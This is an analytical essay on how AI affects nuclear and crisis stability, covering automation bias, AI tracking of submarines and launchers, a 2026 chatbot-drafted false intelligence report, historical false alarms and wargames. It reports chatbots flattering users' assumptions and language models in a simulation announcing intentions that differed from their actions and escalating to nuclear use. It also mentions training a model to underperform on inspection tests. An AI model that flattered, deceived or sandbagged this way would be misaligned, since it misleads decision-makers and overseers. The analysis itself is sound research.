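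The 2026 war between the United States and Iran may be a case of a state overrating its own AI. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power failed again in that war, even with help from AI. But leaders have often expected too much of bombing without any AI, so the failure alone doesn't show that they overrated the AI. Showing that would require evidence that they expected AI to change the result.

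### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, thinks that overrating and underrating often follow one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it actually is, and divides the technology's life into three stages.

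At first, people expect too much of a new technology. Horowitz calls this stage the automation bias period, because users who overrate a machine stop looking for its errors. His everyday example is drivers who follow a navigation app off a bridge. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted a system that had misidentified the planes. Excessive expectations do less harm if the armed forces never field the technology. For example, Robert Fulton offered the British Admiralty a submarine about a century before German submarines did what he had envisioned in the First World War.

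Disappointment follows, and distrust can last while the technology keeps improving. During this trust gap, the technology is better than people believe. Horowitz's main example is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. He cites research finding that the delay probably hurt the Union Army's performance. Not all of the delay was misjudgment, since repeating rifles used more ammunition and factories could not make enough of them at once. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone even when the two had identical capabilities.

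With more experience, beliefs come to match the technology's real performance, which Horowitz calls the calibrated period. He considers the early overconfidence most dangerous for relations between nuclear powers, because a government might trust an unreliable warning system or take chances in a crisis by relying on surveillance it does not have. Distrust is also risky, because a government might not use a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust of a good missile-warning system could be useful, because it keeps the operators checking.

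Horowitz acknowledges that the model has limits. Expectations of DVD and MP3 players rose roughly as fast as the products improved, probably because the improvement was steady. Early accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology and reverse its adoption. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, because its integration into nuclear forces is at too early a stage.

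AI may be especially hard to judge accurately. An officer who has spent a year learning the limits of one model may then be given a very different one, whereas a rifle stays the same while soldiers learn to use it. The wars in which armies use AI may change as well. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, criticizes writers on military AI because they tend to imagine future weapons in present-day wars, as if the nature of war would stay the same.

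The model also describes only one community's beliefs, whereas the balance of power depends on two. If both governments overrate their own and each other's AI to the same degree, the errors may cancel out, leaving their estimates of who would win roughly right. The errors do not cancel if only one government is in the overconfident stage, or if both believe that AI favours whoever strikes first.

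### What experiments show about confidence

Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) tested the link between overconfidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames*. About 200 volunteers predicted how well they would do compared with the other players, then played the leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. As a group, they expected to do better than was possible, since only half of the players can finish in the top half. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often, but the experiment could not separate the effect of testosterone from other differences between the sexes.

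The result supports the claim that people who overrate themselves are more likely to attack, but it does not show that one causes the other. The experimenters measured confidence rather than assigning it at random, so aggressive people may have both expected to win and enjoyed attacking. The volunteers also had no generals or intelligence services to contradict them, and no lives were at stake.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied confidence in AI directly by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty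 of the task also mattered, as did whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

The order differs slightly from that of Horowitz's three stages, where overconfidence comes before distrust. The two findings are compatible because the experiment compared people with different amounts of knowledge at one time, while the stages follow a community over many years. But a government could not safely use the stages to predict what its officers will believe. The experiment's participants were ordinary adults, and trained officers might behave differently. If officers resemble them, the riskiest armed forces would be those that have just begun to use AI and have learned enough to rely on it but not enough to know when it fails.

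### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

The most dangerous mistake a government could make about AI is to misjudge AI's effect on its own or its rival's second-strike capability. Nuclear powers protect that capability largely by hiding missiles on submarines and mobile land launchers. If AI could find all of them, an attacker might destroy them in one strike and escape retaliation.

Horowitz explains how AI could help find mobile launchers and submarines. Drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined the drones' pictures with other intelligence almost immediately. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. The US Office of Naval Research has sponsored work on training AI with ocean data to track better than humans can.

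But after finding a launcher, the attacker still has to identify it, track it, pass its position to a missile or aircraft, and hit it before it moves away. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the strike, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, and an attacker that could keep watching until impact would not need to search at all. However, it would have to watch every launcher at once while its rival tried to hide them.

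Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection and carry enough power to follow a submarine for weeks, and they cannot easily send messages through water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow passages, but Horowitz thinks that even there, tracking them would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturised electronics as well as in AI.

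Even a very good system would not be good enough. The table assumes that the defender has 50 hidden launchers and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The strikes would not be independent. A flaw in the tracking software could let a large part of the force survive, but if the software worked, it might work everywhere. The attacker could not know beforehand which would happen. Fearon sees this as the main reason a disarming strike would remain unreliable even with very advanced AI. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under realistic conditions, so even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

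The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon's countermeasures include decoys, random movements, and disconnecting nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could move them to a large inland lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises a RAND study that reaches a similar conclusion about war in general: AI will improve the search for forces, but better deception, some of it planned by AI, can keep the contest between hiding and finding undecided.

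Fearon's argument is strong for a country with a large and varied nuclear force and time to adapt. It is weaker for one with a few launchers and poor communications, and he concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that remain unchanged. States would then have to restore their deterrents, which would be expensive and could create new dangers.

### What a frightened state might believe

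A state can feel threatened if it believes a rival can find its missiles, even without proof. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) wrote that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing" (quoted in Government Executive, 2018). They added that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that already works.

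An attacker needs much more evidence to justify a disarming strike than its target needs to justify guarding against one. If the attacker would gain 10 from a successful strike and lose 100 from a failed one, it should attack only if it is at least 91 percent sure of success. Suppose the target would lose 100 if the strike succeeded, but could prevent this by dispersing its launchers and putting its forces on alert, and would lose only 2 by doing so. It should take these precautions as soon as it thinks the chance of a successful strike is above 2 percent. Claims about AI could easily create that much doubt even if they were far too weak to persuade anyone to attack.

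The alert may then frighten the other side, because launchers leaving their bases look much the same whether their owner means to protect them or fire them. Each government could prepare because the other was preparing, until one decided that war was coming and that it should strike first. Fearon doubts that AI would lead leaders to plan a first strike by improving their chances of success, but he thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely danger. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust, which he considers feasible.

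Horowitz connects this fear to how states will use AI themselves. A country that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to risk using an unreliable algorithm, but one that doubts it, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be tempted to automate its response so that an attack cannot prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, Perimeter would give local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. A government that overrates its rival's AI may therefore rely too much on its own.

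Horowitz also gives reasons for restraint. Leaders generally want to keep control over nuclear weapons, and armed forces want systems that work. These are good reasons to doubt that a secure nuclear power would automate a launch, but they are weaker for a leader who expects to lose the arsenal or be killed within minutes.

### Selling the ability to track American forces

Companies that sell military AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026) gives an example from the war in Iran. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, uses AI to analyse satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Posts with images attributed to the company showed the movements of two American carrier groups and listed the aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The company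 also claims it can track the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time".

A second Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, said it had located more than 100 American warships and recorded more than 100,000 military movements. It also released what it called a recording of the crews of two American B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other, and later deleted it.

American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether the tracking tools were a real threat. They were more sceptical about the B-2 recording, and doubted that Chinese companies could break into the bombers' communications. Some analysts thought the companies were overstating their abilities. They pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision claimed to have followed the build-up months in advance. But a company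 can correctly count ships near a country without knowing what they are about to do, and Beijing may not have seen or believed MizarVision's analysis.

The claims about ships are plausible up to a point, because an aircraft carrier is large and stays on the surface. But a person familiar with MizarVision's platform said that it uses publicly available Western satellite images and has no real-time access to American sources. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers more than 1,300 kilometres in a day, so a day-old image shows that it was in the region but not where to aim a missile. None of this gives much reason to think that China can find a submarine in the deep ocean.

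The same publicity could mislead governments in different ways. A congressional committee called the threat from China's technology companies "imminent", which could overrate China if the tools are mostly marketing. An American commander who dismissed all the companies' claims because of the doubtful B-2 recording might underrate China's ability to track surface ships. China's leaders could also overrate their forces if they believed the companies' advertisements. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggests that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the surprise in Venezuela and could respond by having companies advertise how much they can see.

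### Why such errors may not lead to war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025, RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak conclude that AI probably won't cause a major war. Mueller gives a general reason for doubt in his chapter of the RAND collection. AI would first have to give leaders a new motive to use force, for example by making them insecure or making them feel invincible. Deterrence would then have to fail as well, because leaders who want to attack must still decide that an attack is worth its risks.

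If AI had a 30 percent chance of creating a motive for war between two rivals, and deterrence then had a 10 percent chance of failing, the risk of war would be 3 percent. Discussions of AI and war often focus on the motive, so they can make war sound more likely than it is.

Mueller also questions whether the motive to attack a rival to stop its progress in AI would be as strong as people assume. He considers such an attack the most relevant route to war, but China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then steal or copy their methods and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use a system that a private laboratory had built. If they were wrong about that, they would be underrating American AI. That mistake would make them less likely to attack, and it would encourage them to provoke the United States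 only if the two countries had some other dispute.

However, Mueller's two conditions are linked. He stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that wrongly believed its AI could find every enemy launcher might see both an opportunity to attack and little risk of retaliation, because it would expect its first strike to destroy the nuclear weapons that would normally deter it.

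## How AI-assisted assessments can mislead leaders in a crisis

In a crisis, one bad report may be enough to give a government a false picture of a rival. In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources.

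### From a question to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to the Israeli outlet Ynetnews, which retold CNN's account, the analyst put this information into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

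The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already flying when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that four sources described the move to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, as Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out. (Retellings that place the incident "last spring" can make it look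 a year older than it is, but it happened during the 2026 war.)

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. On 22 September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. But their letter relied on public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the letter did not independently establish what had happened. Newspapers in several countries repeated the story, but all of them depended on one investigation and its few sources, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the number of articles that half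 a dozen outlets had confirmed it.

"Almost started a war" may also be too strong. In the summer of 1993, American intelligence concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious, but neither side fired a shot. However, China had agreed to that inspection, while the 2026 plan was for an armed boarding during a war. The 2026 plan was probably more dangerous, but nobody can say by how much.

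### How a chatbot's answer gained authority

When officers see a report in the standard format, they normally infer that trained people have weighed the sources. That inference was reasonable when the format took skilled work to produce, but a chatbot can now produce it in seconds, whether or not anyone has weighed the sources. Suppose colleagues check 95 percent of the reports that analysts write themselves, but only half of those that analysts draft with AI. If AI-drafted reports grow to a third of the total, the share that colleagues have checked falls to 80 percent, although the reports look the same as before.

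Rewriting an estimate can also remove its caveats. This often happens as estimates are passed up to a leader, and software that fits a tentative answer into an official template could easily have the same effect. Nobody has published the chatbot's first answer in the ship case, so it is unclear whether that answer contained a warning that disappeared in the second step or sounded certain from the start.

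The way a person questions an AI can also shape its answer. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". For example, a wartime analyst who asks whether a cargo could have nuclear uses may well get a yes, since many ordinary industrial goods could. Defense One (2026) describes research that gives this concern some support. Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence, while Wharton researchers found that people relied on a chatbot even when they knew it was wrong.

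Leaders often want a single number, and AI can easily supply one. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an argument against this, which uses the search for Osama bin Laden as an example. In 2011 President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence, but their estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged by most accounts from about 40 to 95 percent. An AI system might have merged these into a figure such as 63.7 percent, which looks precise but hides what the advisers disagreed about.

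A leader can use disagreement among advisers to decide whether to wait. If all the advisers put the probability at 62 percent for the same reasons, another hour of discussion is unlikely to change much. Now suppose the probability is 90 percent if one source is reliable and 20 percent if it is not, and the source has a 60 percent chance of being reliable. The average is again 62 percent, but an hour spent checking the source could move it to 90 or 20. A leader who sees only the average cannot tell the two situations apart, and might order a raid in the second when it would have been better to check the source first.

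According to the argument that Head Topics summarises, American agencies will probably rely on the same few models, built from overlapping data, so several assessments may agree only because they share an origin. This false corroboration matters less if the agencies' errors are more independent.

Suppose officials initially see a 10 percent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components. Each agency's assessment detects such cargo 80 percent of the time but also wrongly flags 20 percent of innocent ships. One positive assessment raises the probability to about 31 percent, and three raise it to 88 percent if the agencies' errors are independent. If all three agencies put the same data into the same model and repeat its answer, the second and third assessments add no information, and the probability should stay at 31 percent. An official who thought the assessments were independent would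 still put it at 88 percent, nearly three times too high.

Even without AI, many intelligence reports can repeat one source's error. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports based on what he said. Investigators could trace those reports back to him, but a shared error in a language model would be harder to trace, because two analysts who use the model may cite different documents and never learn that the same flaw affected how the model processed both.

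Different parts of the American government use different AI tools under inconsistent rules, officials told CNN. This makes it harder to set one standard for checking AI-generated intelligence, but it may offer some protection against shared errors. That protection could be limited if the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, as a former senior official said in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

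Speed weakens checks partly by giving checkers more work. If a headquarters can verify ten reports a day and its analysts write twelve, it can check 83 percent of them. If AI lets the same analysts write sixty, that share falls to 17 percent. Veteran intelligence officials quoted by Ynetnews say that AI is increasing the pressure to publish quickly. They also think that younger analysts, who are used to such tools, may be more inclined to trust them. The Fudan University scholar Shen Yi has also warned of the danger of putting speed before verification, as quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*.

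The effect of AI can be hard to separate from that of overstretched staff. The senators' letter also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in an American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error for the deaths of more than 150 people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, so much that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If a command has few people to check targets, software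 that proposes more targets will leave more of them unchecked, even if the software itself makes no errors.

### The KGB's score for Soviet strength

While the ship report was wrong about one cargo, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer in the early 1980s to estimate the whole balance of power. Most of what outsiders know about its model comes from a February 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an American advisory panel. The US government declassified the review in 2015.

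According to the review, the model began operating around 1979. The KGB wanted it to warn them if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that the United States might be tempted to strike first. Its database held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic information. Soviet specialists chose the factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The KGB sent the results each month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

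The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and measured the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | The minimum for safety |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerous inferiority |

One source suggested that the Soviet Union might launch a pre-emptive attack if its score fell below 40. The Americans could not determine whether Soviet leaders would have done so.

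The score was an obviously weak guide to whether the Soviet Union was safe. Because the American score was always 100, the Soviet score could fall from 60 to 45 just because American strength grew by a third, with no Soviet decline. And a country with 45 percent of its rival's overall strength can still deter a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Factors that decided a long industrial war in the 1940s were a poor basis for judging whether it could deter an attack.

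The thresholds also implied more precision than the data could have had. Nobody could have chosen 40,000 weights accurately enough to rule out overrating Soviet strength by a seventh. If the specialists had made that error, a reported score of 45 should have been about 39, which is below the threshold.

Through Operation RYAN, the KGB also had its officers abroad watch for signs of preparation for a nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for such information. Moscow took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more. The officers were returning Moscow's own assumptions to it, which is close to what Yarhi-Milo fears AI could do.

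It is unclear how much weight the Politburo gave the scores. Soviet leaders had other reasons to feel insecure in those years, including a weak economy, an American military build-up and the arrival of new American missiles in Europe. The model may have confirmed a fear they already had.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations were already bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and killed all 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

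Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, although he later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is uncertain, though popular accounts often say he did. Some specialists in Soviet nuclear forces doubt that the Soviet Union would have retaliated if he had reported the warning as real, because senior commanders would also have looked for confirmation from radar.

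The system had marked its warning as highly reliable, which gave the warning some of the authority that the ship report got from its standard format. But Petrov knew that a machine had produced the warning and knew something about how that machine might fail. The officials who received the ship report in 2026 apparently learned of the chatbot's part in it only when they re-examined it, so they had less reason to be suspicious at first.

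### How close the war scare came to war

In November 1983, about six weeks after the false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising American readiness.

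The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Nate Jones, who worked for years to get the review declassified, also thinks the danger was real. But in May 1984, American intelligence had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow did not expect an attack during the exercise.

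Historians have good evidence of the alert but much less of what Soviet leaders believed. An unnecessary precaution does far less harm than a surprise attack, so the Soviets could have ordered the alert out of real fear or as routine caution during a rival's nuclear exercise. Miles's reading seems to fit the surviving evidence about the leaders somewhat better. Even on that reading, the episode carried risk, because Perroots could have responded with an alert of his own, giving each side a new reason to worry.

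If Miles is right, the KGB model is evidence that a bad measure of the balance of power can reach a superpower's leaders every month, but not that such a measure nearly caused a war.

### Why signals become harder to read

Perroots could assume that the aircraft were on alert because people had given orders. That inference is less secure with uncrewed machines. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied that it had planned to hit targets in Poland, Belarus said electronic jamming had sent drones off course, and President Trump suggested that the incursion could have been a mistake.

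Those were simple drones that needed no advanced AI. A system that chose its own route or target would add another possible explanation, that it had done something its commanders neither ordered nor expected.

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A has decided to start a conflict. If A has, there is a 20 percent chance that one of its drones will fire on a B patrol boat this week. If A has not, there is a 1 percent chance that one will fire by accident. If a drone fires, B should raise its estimate of the chance that A has decided to start a conflict from 20 percent to 83 percent. If autonomous weapons raise the chance of an accident to 5 percent, the same shot should raise B's estimate only to 50 percent.

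This doubt could prevent a war if B waits for more evidence before it retaliates. It could also leave B unprepared for a real attack, or leave A unable to send a clear warning without attacking. If B has not noticed that accidents are now more common, it will still react as though the probability of hostility were 83 percent.

If A truthfully blames the software, its explanation may not help much. B cannot simply believe it, because a government that had ordered the shot would have every reason to say the same thing. Russia's accurate warning to Germany in July 1914 had little effect for a similar reason. A hotline would let A explain sooner but would not by itself make the explanation believable.

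Fabricated video can interfere with estimates of military strength during a battle. During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, somebody altered footage from 2024 so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit losing two fighter aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat traced the original footage. The false version had about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as genuine.

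The invented admission was about whose air force was doing better, one of the main things each side wanted to know. There is no sign that either government acted on it, and both had radar and reports from their own pilots. The video is more likely to have affected the public. Even a fake that circulates for only one day does so for a quarter of a four-day conflict, and leaders may find it harder to accept a ceasefire if their voters believe their side is winning.

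Forgeries also make it easier to deny real recordings. India did not publicly acknowledge until the end of May that it had lost aircraft in the fighting, and it did not say how many. Before then, people who saw a photograph of wreckage had little official information to check it against, and could dismiss it as fake if they disliked what it showed.

### What crisis games have found

No two governments have been through a nuclear crisis with modern AI, so researchers have tried to simulate one. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Wong and colleagues (2020) describe an early attempt at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their wargame took place in a future East Asia where AI and autonomous systems were common. Human players represented the United States, China and other countries in the region as a confrontation developed.

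The speed of the autonomous systems caused the conflict to escalate beyond what the players had intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A human captain may notice that an enemy ship is turning away and hold fire, but a system that responds to any ship within a certain distance will not, unless its designers thought of that case.

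This was one game, so it shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often. An outcome seen in a single trial is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. The result also depends on how the game's designers decided the imaginary machines would behave. A leader might learn from the game which orders to think about before a crisis, but cannot use it to estimate how likely a war is.

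In *Algorithmic Stability*, a 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias tested whether players managing a crisis between nuclear-armed states would escalate differently if they were given different information about a rival's AI capabilities. They found no statistically significant difference in escalation. Players combined diplomatic, economic and military measures, and looked for ways to limit the danger even when they were unsure what the rival's AI could do.

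The finding counts against the idea that doubt about a rival's AI makes people reckless, but small experiments often miss real effects. If 30 percent of informed groups and 50 percent of uninformed groups would resort to force, an experiment with 15 groups of each kind would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The players were also thinking about AI as one part of a crisis they had just learned about. Real leaders might have spent years forming different beliefs about the balance of power, which a short game can't easily reproduce.

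In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), of King's College London, replaced the human players with three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its rival would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

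In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. The models could also make concessions, from small ones to surrender, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them, but when it faced a deadline, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of those games.

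Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. Its rival then had to judge whether the added severity was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, so escalation came partly from the models' choices and partly from the accident rate Payne had set.

These results are poor evidence of what a president would do. The models had no cities to lose or voters to answer to, and a system trained on stories and strategy texts may treat a nuclear strike as one more move in a game. Human leaders have made concessions in nuclear crises, as both Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. The three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

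The simulations are more relevant to leaders who ask such models for advice. A model that never suggests a concession leaves out options that might end a crisis, and a president who reads only its summary may not notice the omission. However, Payne's models were playing to win. If an official asked a model to list every option, it might well include concessions. Testing that would require using the models as advisers.

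### The case that AI can make crises safer

Many of the worst mistakes described so far involved no AI. People misjudged the *Yinhe*'s cargo, believed Curveball and assumed in 1950 that China would stay out of Korea. A fair test is whether officials make fewer serious errors with AI than without it, and one false report about a ship is not enough evidence to judge that.

AI could help by finding evidence that officials have overlooked or do not want to see. In 1950, a system that listed foreign assessments contradicting Washington's might have shown Acheson India's view of China, though he could still have ignored it. Software can also read far more intercepted messages than people can and compare a cargo list with shipping records in several languages.

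Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can improve human judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions and a language model to consult. People who used a strong model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those who used a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. A model set up to be overconfident produced a similar improvement. One explanation is that people benefit from arguing with a model even when its advice is poor. However, the questions did not involve a crisis, and the forecasters were not under pressure to answer within the hour.

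Machines are also useful for checking other machines. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers compared the display with satellite and radar data and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. AI might be able to make such comparisons faster and across more sources. But the check worked in 1979 because the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty data. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of false reports, only 4 percent get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and tend to miss the same reports, the figure could stay near 20 percent.

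AI could also give leaders more time. If a government has 24 hours to respond to a threat and its analysts need 12 to translate and compare the evidence, AI that does the same work in two would free ten hours for checking and diplomacy. But if the government believes that its rival is also moving faster, it may decide that it has to respond in 14 hours, which leaves it no more time to think than before. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI, partly to speed up military decisions. In the ship case, any time that AI saved evidently did not go into checking, since the aircraft took off before anyone looked at the report again.

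## What could make estimates more reliable or errors less costly

The American plan to board a Chinese ship in 2026 collapsed because somebody reread the intelligence report in time. To depend less on such luck, a government can look for better evidence about its rivals or analyse its evidence more carefully. It can also arrange for more time and better contacts, so that a wrong estimate does less damage before someone corrects it.

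An imperfect remedy can still help. In the bargaining example where only one side knows the odds, narrowing the other side's uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.15 lowers the probability of war from one half to one third.

### Counting chips and testing models

Two governments could declare their large data centres and let each other check the declarations against satellite images, electricity use and chip makers' sales records. Inspectors could then visit some of the sites and compare the chips there with the declarations.

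An accurate count of a country's chips limits what it could do in secret. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train a leading model, and inspectors can account for all but 5,000 of the country's chips. The missing chips would need 1,800 days, about five years, to do the same training. But if better methods halve the computing needed every year, three years later the same 5,000 chips could train an equally good model in 225 days. Inspectors would have to keep improving their count to give the same reassurance.

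Sales records may also become less useful. American export licensing records give Washington some idea of how many advanced chips Chinese companies buy, but they don't include chips that China makes at home. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

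Shared tests would add some evidence about the models themselves. If governments agreed on a test, a harness and marking rules, analysts would be less likely to repeat the mismatched comparison that followed GPT-6 Astra's release. However, a state that wanted to look weak could submit an older model or train its best one to do badly. A supervised test shows only the minimum a country's AI can do, so it can correct a rival's underestimate but cannot reassure a rival that suspects the country of hiding something better.

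### What inspections give away

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely agree to limit their arms. A state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side so large an advantage that it would rather break the deal.

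The two requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose B would gain 0.3 of the prize by arming secretly if undetected and lose 0.2 if caught. B then stays honest only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. A's spies alone would catch it 20 percent of the time, so inspections would have to raise the total chance to 60 percent.

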